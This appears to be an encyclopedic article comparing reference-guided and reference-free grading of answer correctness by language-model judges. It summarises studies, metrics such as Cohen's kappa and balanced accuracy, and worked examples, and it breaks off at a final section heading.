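# Reference-Guided and Reference-Free Grading of Answer Correctness by Language Models

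## Two ways for a language model to grade an answer

Language models now grade a large share of the answers that other language models produce. Researchers call the model that grades a judge, and the answer it grades the candidate answer. Some judges also receive a reference, which is an answer or worked solution supplied as correct (also called a gold answer or answer key). Grading is reference-guided if the judge has a reference or a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and reference-free if it has only the question and the candidate answer. People who build evaluations disagree about when reference-free grading is good enough, and much of the disagreement is about where the judge gets its knowledge of the right answer.

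*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two answers to an arithmetic question without a reference answer. The question asked how much a customer pays for five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but the two candidate answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 calculated the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, then wrote that they add up to $295 and accepted that answer. When the researchers asked it the same question without showing it the candidate answers, it got $280. GPT-4 could therefore do the sum, but seeing the wrong total misled it. This is an example of anchoring, the influence of a candidate answer on what the judge takes to be the right answer.

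The short reference-free prompt for a single answer tells the model to act as an impartial judge and weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It then gives the question and the candidate answer, and requires the judge to finish with a rating from 1 to 10. The reference-guided prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for mathematics has the judge compare two candidate answers. It lists only correctness and helpfulness as qualities to weigh, adds a reference answer, and tells the judge to start by comparing the candidates with it. If the reference answer is $280, the judge can tell that $295 is wrong without adding up the book prices.

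Written as functions, the two protocols differ by one argument:

verdict = J(question, candidate)

verdict = J(question, candidate, reference)

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) defines reference-guided grading in much this way, with J as the judge and true or false as the verdict. Adding a reference as an input changes J's task from judging whether the candidate answer is true to judging whether it agrees with the reference. The two tasks are equivalent only if the reference is correct and allows for every acceptable answer.

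Some recent prompts explicitly instruct the judge to check agreement with the reference rather than truth. Under the prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge may accept an answer only if it means the same as the reference, and may not use outside knowledge. The prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search the web, includes "do not attempt to solve the problem". If someone had mistakenly entered $295 as the reference, a judge that followed these instructions would accept $295. For open-ended tasks, the judge may instead assess similarity, as in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where it picks whichever of two outputs is closer to the reference.

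Judges don't always follow the reference, even when told to. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that many judges then ignored the reference and relied on what they had learned in training. Other prompts deliberately leave room for the judge's own knowledge. The judge prompt for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tells the judge to compare the answer with the reference but give full marks to any valid variation, and the reference isn't enough to determine which variations are valid.

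The choice between the two protocols is older than language-model judges. BLEU and ROUGE, which are used to score translations and summaries, measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference, and *Text Generation* (2024) notes that these scores often match human opinion poorly. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) explains that researchers developed metrics that need no references because references are also expensive and, for dialogue, hard to write. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) objects that using such a metric amounts to having one text generator grade another.

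### What a judge can receive besides the answer

The simplest reference is a short answer, such as a name, date, or number. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the judge extracts the final answer from a long response and compares it with the reference, accepting abbreviations and aliases but not partly correct answers.

A worked solution gives the judge the steps as well as the final answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with experts in business and finance to write 160 questions with full solutions. Good references like these take work to produce, as each question took about an hour to create and each solution went through at least two checks.

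A rubric breaks grading into criteria, often with points attached. In the usual setup, described in *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge receives the question, the candidate answer and a single criterion, and returns true or false. The answer earns that criterion's points if the judge returns true.

Judges can also receive source documents. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, the judge reads what an agent retrieved and decides whether it supports a given claim. Human annotators checked the judge on ten randomly chosen search runs and put its accuracy at 91%. Such documents don't state the answer, so the judge still has to draw an inference from them.

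Finally, the judge can write the reference itself. It answers the question first, and the evaluator then pastes that answer into the grading prompt as though it were an answer key. Zheng and colleagues tested self-generated references like these as a fix for GPT-4's mistakes in grading mathematics. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) applies a related but stricter method called commit-first grading, in which the judge must write down its own answer before it may use the candidate answer.

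Short answers, worked solutions and documents normally come from outside the judge, as does a rubric if someone else wrote it. A self-generated reference comes from the judge itself, even if it looks like an answer key in the prompt.

A reference answer can also come from outside the judge and still be wrong. *SearchArt* (2026), another project that trains search agents, had a strong language model write both questions and answers from a graph of linked facts. For longer research tasks, it used published surveys and reports as the reference answers and had a model write a question that each would answer. These references come from outside the judge, but another model wrote many of them, and how far to trust them depends on the project's filters.

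### Where judges do the grading

Benchmark scoring is the most visible use. Judges are also used in training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries. *Olmo 3* gets that score from a judge on tasks where no program can check the result. Companies also use judges to monitor the quality of systems already in service, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists continuous monitoring among the uses that cheap grading makes possible. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point to hundreds of documented deployments and describe judges as the dominant way to score without references in production. That makes sense, since nobody has written an answer in advance to a customer's new question.

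Off-the-shelf software supports both protocols. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) surveys 27 default judge configurations in evaluation packages from eight vendors. Thirteen of them supply a reference. Nine prompt the judge to solve the problem step by step with the candidate answer already in view, which is roughly GPT-4's position in the book-price example.

Many projects first try a check that takes less compute than a judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, train small models on mathematics, code and search tasks, and call a judge mainly when such a check fails. On most of their search questions, a program first looks for an exact match between the model's final answer and a list of stored answers. If it finds one, the judge isn't called. If it doesn't, and the response contains a final answer, the judge (OpenAI's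 gpt-5.6-luna) gets the question, the stored answers, the full response and the extracted answer, and decides whether the meaning is the same, so "USA" passes for "United States". In mathematics, a symbolic checker compares the answers, and the judge is called only where the reference is a description in words that no program can match. The exception is BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with long free-form answers, where the judge grades everything.

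In the search pipeline, the judge grades only the answers that exact matching rejected, so it can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. Wrongly accepting an answer raises the score, while wrongly rejecting one leaves the score where exact matching had it. The main concern with grading in this order is therefore that the judge accepts wrong answers.

### How to test a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with ground truth, meaning whether each answer is correct, as established independently of the judge. Often a panel of people establishes this. Krumdick and colleagues had three analysts with finance degrees grade each of 1,200 answers. The analysts could consult anything except chatbots, and any mistake made an answer wrong. The researchers then discarded the 13% of cases where the panel reached no clear verdict. Badshah and Sajjad used three graduate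 students and took the majority vote. In both studies the human graders could see the reference, so a bad reference could mislead them as well as the judge.

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A model answers 100 questions and gets 20 right. A judge then grades all 100 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 71 | 80 |
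| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 9 out of 80, or about 11%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 6 out of 20, or 30%.

Agreement is the share of all verdicts that match ground truth. Here it is 14 plus 71 out of 100, or 85%. A judge that rejected every answer without reading it would reach 80%, only five percentage points lower, because 80 of the 100 answers are wrong.

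Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement p_o, subtracts the agreement p_e that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, the judge accepts 23% of answers, and 20% are correct. If it accepted the same share at random, 0.23 × 0.20 = 4.6% of all answers would be correct and accepted, and 0.77 × 0.80 = 61.6% would be wrong and rejected. These sum to a p_e of 0.662, so kappa is 0.188 / 0.338, or about 0.56. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) follows the convention that values between 0.4 and 0.6 are "moderate". For the judge that rejects everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.80, so kappa is 0.

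The correction matters with real judges too. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them and report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preference votes, goes with a kappa of only about 0.48. (Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that the human voters called a tie, which probably explains some of the gap.)

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. If only 5 of the 100 answers were correct and the judge's two error rates stayed the same, agreement would rise to 88% and kappa would fall to about 0.31. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend the measure in their title, the mean of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. For this judge, that is the mean of 70% and 88.75%, or about 0.79, whatever the proportion of correct answers. The judge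 that rejects everything gets 0.5, the same as chance. In 100,000 simulated comparisons between judges, balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

A leaderboard would report the model's accuracy as 23%, because the judge accepted 23 answers, but the true accuracy is 20%. The two figures are close only because the judge's errors nearly cancel. It accepted nine wrong answers and rejected six right ones. If the same judge graded a model that is right 60% of the time, it would report 46.5%. The reported gap between the two models would then be 23.5 points, when the true gap is 40. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge tends to overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones.

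Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct the distortion by subtracting the false positive rate from the reported accuracy, then dividing by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on correct and on wrong answers: (0.23 − 0.1125) / (0.70 − 0.1125) = 0.20. But measuring the error rates requires a sample of answers that people have already graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that every evaluation report state whether its scores are raw or corrected and give the judge's measured quality.

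People who work on judges tend to hold one of three views. The first is that a judge needs a reference to grade correctness. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that without one, a judge can rely only on its own ability to solve the question. The second is that a capable enough judge does not need a reference. Supporters of this view can cite GPT-4, which agreed with human voters on MT-Bench about as often as the voters agreed with each other. The third is that references are themselves unreliable, so a judge that relies only on a reference inherits its gaps, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports for short answers.

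## The view that grading correctness requires a reference answer

The case for requiring a reference answer rests on a comparison with marking exams. A teaching assistant who can't solve a question can still mark it fairly with an answer key, but without one can only go by whether an answer looks right, so the marks mean very little. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives its human graders reference answers and instructs them to mark a model's answer as its teacher would mark an exam, accepting it if it means the same as one of the references. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" fails, while "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. With the reference, a grader can see that "December" is too vague without knowing what happened on December 20.

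People who hold this view accept that a judge may be able to answer a question correctly without a reference, but an evaluator usually can't tell which questions those are. The most useful benchmark questions are ones that current models often get wrong, so a judge of similar ability will often get them wrong too.

### What the judge doesn't see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, turn this intuition into an argument about information. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. Human annotators had marked this reply as an error because one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The researchers showed a judge the reply alone three times, and it found nothing wrong each time. When they added the passages,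 the judge flagged the error and cited the price range.

The general form of the argument is short. Suppose an answer y is acceptable in situation w, where the passages don't mention cost, and unacceptable in situation w′, where they do. A judge that sees only y has the same input in both situations, so it has the same basis for a verdict:

verdict in w = J(y) = verdict in w′

It must therefore be wrong in one of them, however capable it is. The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this result, by which no processing can add information that the input didn't contain.

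A judge also has whatever it learned in training, which Kumar and colleagues treat as a second, unreliable source of information. How much this helps depends on the question. If the answer depends on a fact outside the prompt, such as a date or the contents of a document, a judge that didn't learn the fact in training can't produce it by thinking for longer. In mathematics the question usually determines the answer, so the judge has the information it needs but may be unable to work out the answer. GPT-4, for example, had every price in the book-price question. The information argument therefore can't establish that judges need a reference for mathematics, and showing that they do requires testing how well they grade without one.

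Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on facts outside the prompt, using 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. Without the documents, the judges' balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above chance. With the documents, they were between 0.775 and 0.795. A document isn't a reference answer, but the result fits the argument, since using a more expensive judge did almost nothing to make up for the missing information. The researchers note that a plateau across three judges doesn't prove that no judge could do better. Most of their theory's numerical predictions also failed, so the measurements support the view better than the theory does.

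### An experiment with finance experts

If the exam-key argument is right, a judge without a reference should grade answers fairly well when it can answer the question itself and badly when it can't. Krumdick and colleagues tested this prediction in *No Free Labels*, using their expert-written finance questions.

The 160 finance questions form 80 two-part conversations. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and another $9,000 at the end, and the question is how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The reference solution spreads the $21,000 total evenly, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. Since Abigail has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, she must record the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense. An answer that treated the $3,000 payment as the year's expense would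 be wrong, but a judge without knowledge of the accounting rule might not detect the error.

The researchers added 40 questions from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, after correcting faulty reference answers there. Six models answered all 200 questions: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 34B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used human grades of these answers as the ground truth for testing the judges and to identify which questions each model had answered correctly itself. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, while the other five models answered between 35% and 52% correctly.

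Five of the six models then worked as judges. (Gemma 2 2B couldn't reliably produce verdicts in the required format.) Each judge graded under three conditions:

- None: the judge saw no reference.
- Self: the judge saw a self-generated reference, which nobody had checked.
- Human: the judge saw the expert-written reference.

In single grading, the judge received one answer and labeled it correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it received one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge picked a different answer when the order changed. Judges could reason step by step before deciding, and the final verdict was the majority of five runs.

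The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human graders, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | Pairwise: None | Pairwise: Self | Pairwise: Human | Single: None | Single: Self | Single: Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
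| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
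| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's pairwise kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. If there were no ties, it would have picked the correct answer about 89% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The expert reference raised the two kappas to 0.92 and 0.83, which closed most of the gap. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference raised kappa to 0.86 where that answer was right and lowered it to 0.16 where it was wrong, although the uncertainty ranges for 0.16 and 0.30 overlap.

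Single grading is closer to how evaluators use judges in practice, and the judges did worse at it. Without a reference, no judge had a kappa above 0.18 on questions it had answered incorrectly, and Phi-4's was 0.03, which is close to guessing. With the expert reference, the five judges' kappas on such questions ranged from 0.56 to 0.81.

When GPT-4o graded single answers with the expert reference, its kappa was higher on the questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had solved (0.59). Failing a question seems unlikely to make a model better at grading it. Kappa depends on the share of answers that are correct, which would differ between the two groups, and the 0.81 has a margin of ±0.13. Comparing conditions within a row is therefore safer than comparing rows, and in every row of the table the expert reference gave the highest kappa in both kinds of grading.

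Krumdick and colleagues report that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, can grade the same answers better with an expert reference than the larger GPT-4o can without one. In single grading, Qwen's two kappas with the reference were 0.54 and 0.56, compared with 0.46 and 0.16 for GPT-4o without it. The researchers also compared the judges with older automatic methods, such as word-overlap scores. Even the worst judge with an expert reference beat the best of these methods, while some judges without a reference did no better than word-overlap scores.

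The reference doesn't seem to need a human author. For questions that the annotators confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges its answer as the reference. Average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for expert-written references and 0.46 for none. On questions that the judge itself had failed, the three figures were 0.52, 0.57 and 0.22. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a correct answer, and the judges did worse with deliberately wrong references than with none. The researchers conclude that having a model draft the references can save work, but that people still have to check them.

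Judges were also more lenient toward their own answers, with a higher false positive rate on average, and the difference was largest when they had no reference or one they had generated themselves. This fits the exam-key argument, because a model that makes a mistake when answering is likely to miss it when grading. The expert reference reduced both the errors and the leniency. Badshah and Sajjad's reference-guided judges similarly showed no significant bias toward their own answers and could accurately grade questions they had failed to answer.

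### How far the finance experiment goes

Most of the questions come from one domain, which the researchers chose so that the same experts could write the questions and grade the answers. The judges date from 2024, and the best of them failed about a third of the finance questions. Newer models can presumably solve more. If the pattern in the table holds for those models, they would need a reference on fewer questions, but an evaluator would still have to know which ones. The study gives some support to both sides, since GPT-4o reached a respectable pairwise kappa of 0.78 without a reference on questions it could solve.

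The 164 answers that the researchers discarded because they had no clear verdict were probably among the hardest to grade, so keeping them might have lowered the judges' kappas. The annotators also disagreed on some of the remaining answers, since all three agreed on only 54% of the original 1,200.

A more awkward problem is that in the Human condition the annotators and the judge worked from the same key. A mistake in the key could lead both to the same wrong verdict, which would count as agreement, so kappa in the Human columns may be somewhat too high. This probably can't explain a rise from 0.16 to 0.81, though, because the annotators on the finance questions knew the subject well enough to notice most errors.

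### The same judges on other questions

Several other groups have tested judges with and without a reference, on different subjects and with newer models. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, collected 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A little over half of the questions are mathematics, and the rest are logic and general reasoning. At least two people checked each answer. Because exactly half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses should get 50%, and accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy. These are some of the results, in percent:

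| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2 | 44.5 |

Removing the reference raised Qwen3-32B's share of wrong verdicts from about 4% to 21%. Model size mattered much less than the reference. Qwen3-1.7B with a reference scored slightly higher than Qwen3-235B without one, even though the larger model has well over 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The exception is Llama 3.2 1B, which scored below 50% with or without a reference, since a reference helps only a judge that can compare an answer with it.

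Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found an even larger difference on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They call reference-guided grading "answer matching" when the judge only has to decide whether the candidate answer is equivalent to the reference. A rule-based program supplied the ground truth, and the researchers used Scott's pi to measure the judges' agreement with it. Scott's pi is similar to Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement slightly differently. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether an answer was correct and 0.98 when it had the reference. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference.

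They then removed the options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice benchmarks that cover many academic subjects. Four models answered in their own words, and the correct option served as the reference. Two people graded about 800 answers from each benchmark, using web searches and calculators. The better models that compared answers with the reference agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Every judge without a reference did worse. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

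The shared-key problem from the finance study applies here too. The program that graded MATH compares answers with the reference. The human graders on the other two benchmarks did the same because the questions were too specialised for them to grade any other way. Some of the agreement therefore comes from using the same references, and the advantage of answer matching depends on the quality of those references.

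Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied judges in three languages. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings. The researchers compared a sample with human grades and found that the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human graders. They recommend testing a reference-free judge on a sample that has references before using it.

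*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions about solar cells, where withholding the answer key made grading worse by more than any difference between the judges.

Judges without a reference can be too strict as well as too generous. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to look for errors in 500 question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval, a dataset that includes deliberately false answers. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 without the reference and 0.919 with it. In a related test on the same dataset, the judge rejected 54% of the correct answers when it had no reference, which may be partly because its instructions listed kinds of error to look for. Part of the improvement from the reference is trivial, because the correct answers in HaluEval repeat the reference and recognising them takes hardly any judgment. The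 false answers are a more informative test, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference.

When the researchers in the same experiments also hid the question and showed the judge only the answer, balanced accuracy surprisingly rose by 0.145, and the share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 54% to 20%. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own view of the answer and compare the candidate answer with it. If so, the result bears on the exam-key argument, because a judge without a reference may in effect be marking from its own key, which was often wrong on these questions. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the explanation is uncertain.

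### Why comparing answers is easier

All of these results make sense if comparing an answer with a reference is an easier task than checking it without one. Chandak and colleagues set out the difference by defining three tasks for a question Q, a candidate answer r and a reference a:

solve: G(Q) → an answer

verify: V(Q, r) → correct or incorrect

match: M(Q, r, a) → equivalent or not

A reference-free judge has to verify, while a reference-guided judge only has to match. If a question has a single correct answer, a model that can solve and match can also verify, by working out its own answer and comparing the candidate answer with it:

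V(Q, r) = M(Q, r, G(Q))

Without a reference answer, the judge has to compare the response with its own answer to the question, which works only if its own answer is right. When the evaluator supplies a reference answer, the judge no longer needs to solve the question, so an error in solving it can't affect the verdict. The judge still has to compare the response with the reference, but this may be as simple as converting units or recognising a paraphrase.

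Verifying an answer doesn't have to involve solving the problem, since someone who can't solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it. Chandak and colleagues compared the two abilities in Qwen models of different sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH. A model got credit for verifying a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one when it saw them separately. Accuracy at verifying was close to accuracy at solving, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. So on benchmarks like these, judging a given answer is not much easier for a model than producing one.

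The clearest evidence that matching needs much less ability comes from *BERT-as-a-Judge*. Its researchers took a text encoder, a kind of model that classifies text and doesn't generate any, and trained it on about a million examples of a question, a candidate answer and a reference. It has 210 million parameters, yet it was about as accurate as judges up to 70 times its size. They then trained a version that never saw the question. On mathematics, its accuracy was 93.9%, exactly the same as with the question. A model that can't see the problem can't be solving it, so this one must have been getting its verdicts from the comparison alone. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.3%. It fell further, from 89.2% to 84.2%, on questions about a passage of text, where the wording of the question helps to settle whether two phrases mean the same thing. (A larger model with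 access to the references supplied the correct verdicts for these tests, and human graders agreed with it 97.5% of the time.)

Very small models do seem to need training to grade answers. In the same tests, the released version of Qwen3-0.6B got 58.7% of verdicts right on MATH, and training on the encoder's data raised that to 90.5%. Larger judges didn't need this training, and letting them reason before giving a verdict didn't make them more accurate. Yan and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained specifically to compare answers. One with half a billion parameters reached 82.5% on VerifyBench with a reference, again slightly better than Qwen3-235B without one.

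Judges still make mistakes when matching answers to a reference. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two, even though all five had the reference. About 71% of these answers are wrong, so a judge could score 71% by rejecting everything. Qwen3-32B, one of the five, scored 72%. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, which wasn't among the five, scored 88%. Typical mistakes were rejecting an answer because it listed the right values in a different order or left a formula unsimplified. The researchers also used judges of varying quality to train a small model on mathematics, and the weaker judges could leave it worse than before, even though they had references. *Judging Against the Reference* found that judges sometimes ignore the reference, so some of them are doing more than matching.

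### Questions with more than one right answer

The argument for references is strongest when a question has one correct answer, and much of the evidence comes from such questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and that had a unique answer. Their results therefore leave out more than half of the original questions, with particularly large losses in law, psychology and history. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers.

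Comparing an answer with a reference can even be harder than checking the answer directly. Chandak and colleagues describe a question that asks for any network of points and lines with a certain property, such as containing a loop. Checking a proposed network for a loop is easy. A reference would show only one of many acceptable networks, and deciding whether two large networks have the same structure can be difficult. A reference-free judge or a short program would grade this question better than a judge that relies on a reference.

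Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem when they had a judge check news summaries for errors, one sentence at a time. With the original article, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding a correct, human-written summary as a reference lowered balanced accuracy to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences that the judge rejected from 31% to 70%. With the reference summary alone, balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than when the judge had neither text. The researchers attribute the drop to the judge treating anything missing from the reference as an error, although two good summaries of the same article can include different facts.

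## The view that a capable judge can grade without a reference

Confidence in reference-free judges goes back to the MT-Bench experiment. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-part questions, most of which have no reference answer, and asked 58 people, mainly graduate students, to vote on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 compared the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a voter 85% of the time on the first part of each question, and two voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

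Supporters of reference-free grading go further and hold that a capable judge can tell whether an answer is correct. They point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and that a judge can reason at length, run programs and search the web. They also argue that most questions people ask have no written reference, so nobody could use a judge on them if grading correctness always required one. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a grading method that needs a reference solution and a mark scheme for every problem, and concedes that peer reviewers of a new theorem have neither. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) reports a similar restriction in training, where reliance on well-structured reference answers has limited much of the work to mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

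### What GPT-4 gained by solving the problem first

A judge can agree with voters about which answer is better and still be wrong about which answer is correct. To test whether GPT-4 could judge correctness, Zheng and colleagues paired the answers of two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 trials, and failed a trial if it called a wrong answer correct.

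| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Step by step | Solve the problem first, with both answers in view | 6 of 20 |
| Reference | Compare both answers with a reference | 3 of 20 |

For the last row, GPT-4 wrote its own reference without seeing the candidate answers. No information came from anyone else, so the experiment shows how much a judge gains by solving a problem before it sees other answers to it, although people often cite the row as evidence that judges need references.

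The step-by-step prompt also told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently, but it included the candidate answers. In many cases GPT-4 made exactly the same mistake as one of them. In one logic puzzle, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas cost more than both. Two candidate answers said no, and GPT-4 called both accurate. When the researchers gave it the puzzle without the candidate answers, it correctly answered yes. Later work on commit-first grading builds on this difference between solving a problem with and without candidate answers in view.

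The sample is tiny, with 20 trials on only ten questions. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is probably real, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The method also depends on GPT-4 being able to solve the problem, since Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's own wrong answer mostly didn't help as a reference.

### When checking is easier than solving

Checking is easier when the question itself supplies a test that a correct answer must pass. One MT-Bench question asks for an x such that f(x) = 0, where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. Solving a cubic equation takes some work. If the candidate answer is x = 2, the judge only has to substitute it:

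4 × 2³ − 9 × 2 − 14 = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0

The answer x = 2 passes because f(2) = 0, while x = 3 would fail because f(3) = 67. The judge can check this by substitution, without a reference or a method for solving cubics. But if the question asked for every real root, substitution would show that 2 is a root without ruling out others.

Running a program can work in the same way. Suppose a candidate program is meant to sort a list of numbers but removes duplicates by mistake. A judge that can execute code runs it on the list 3, 1, 3 and gets 1, 3. The judge can tell the program is wrong because a 3 is missing, without writing its own sorting program. A correct output would be weaker evidence, since the program might still fail on another list.

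Facts that someone has to look up are different. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the example of a question about who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted the candidate answer, Steve Carell, as a "well-documented fact", but the right answer is Johnny Depp. The question gives no way to check the name, so a judge able to correct the answer could have answered the question itself.

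A count over many records is no easier to check than to produce. If the question is how many of 5,000 invoices are overdue and the candidate answer is 212, the judge has to count the overdue invoices again. Even if the answer came with a list of the 212 invoices, checking the list would show only that at least 212 are overdue. The judge would still have to go through the other 4,788 to confirm that none of them are overdue.

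Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found much the same divide when they tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. The judges saw only the problem and the candidate answer. The researchers measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

This estimates how much more often a model would be right if it kept producing answers until the judge accepted one. In the earlier 100-question example, the model was right 20% of the time, and the judge accepted 14 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. About 61% of the accepted answers were correct, so the gain is 41 percentage points.

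Gains were highest on Sudoku, on 3SAT (a logic puzzle about satisfying a list of conditions) and on two sets of school mathematics problems. They were lower on tests of general and specialist knowledge. Matrix multiplication wasn't in the high-gain group either, even though a judge can quickly check a proposed product by multiplying a random vector by it and by the two original matrices in turn, then comparing the results. The judges may not have known this check or thought to apply it.

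Even so, better solvers were generally better judges, which fits what Chandak and colleagues found for Qwen models. The advantage of checking over solving is therefore a matter of degree on most benchmarks and depends on the task.

How well a judge grades without a reference also depends on which model wrote the answer. In Lu and colleagues' tests, gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from another model family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the ones it was grading, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them better at judging other families' answers but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which matters for anyone who trains a model on its own grades.

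### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

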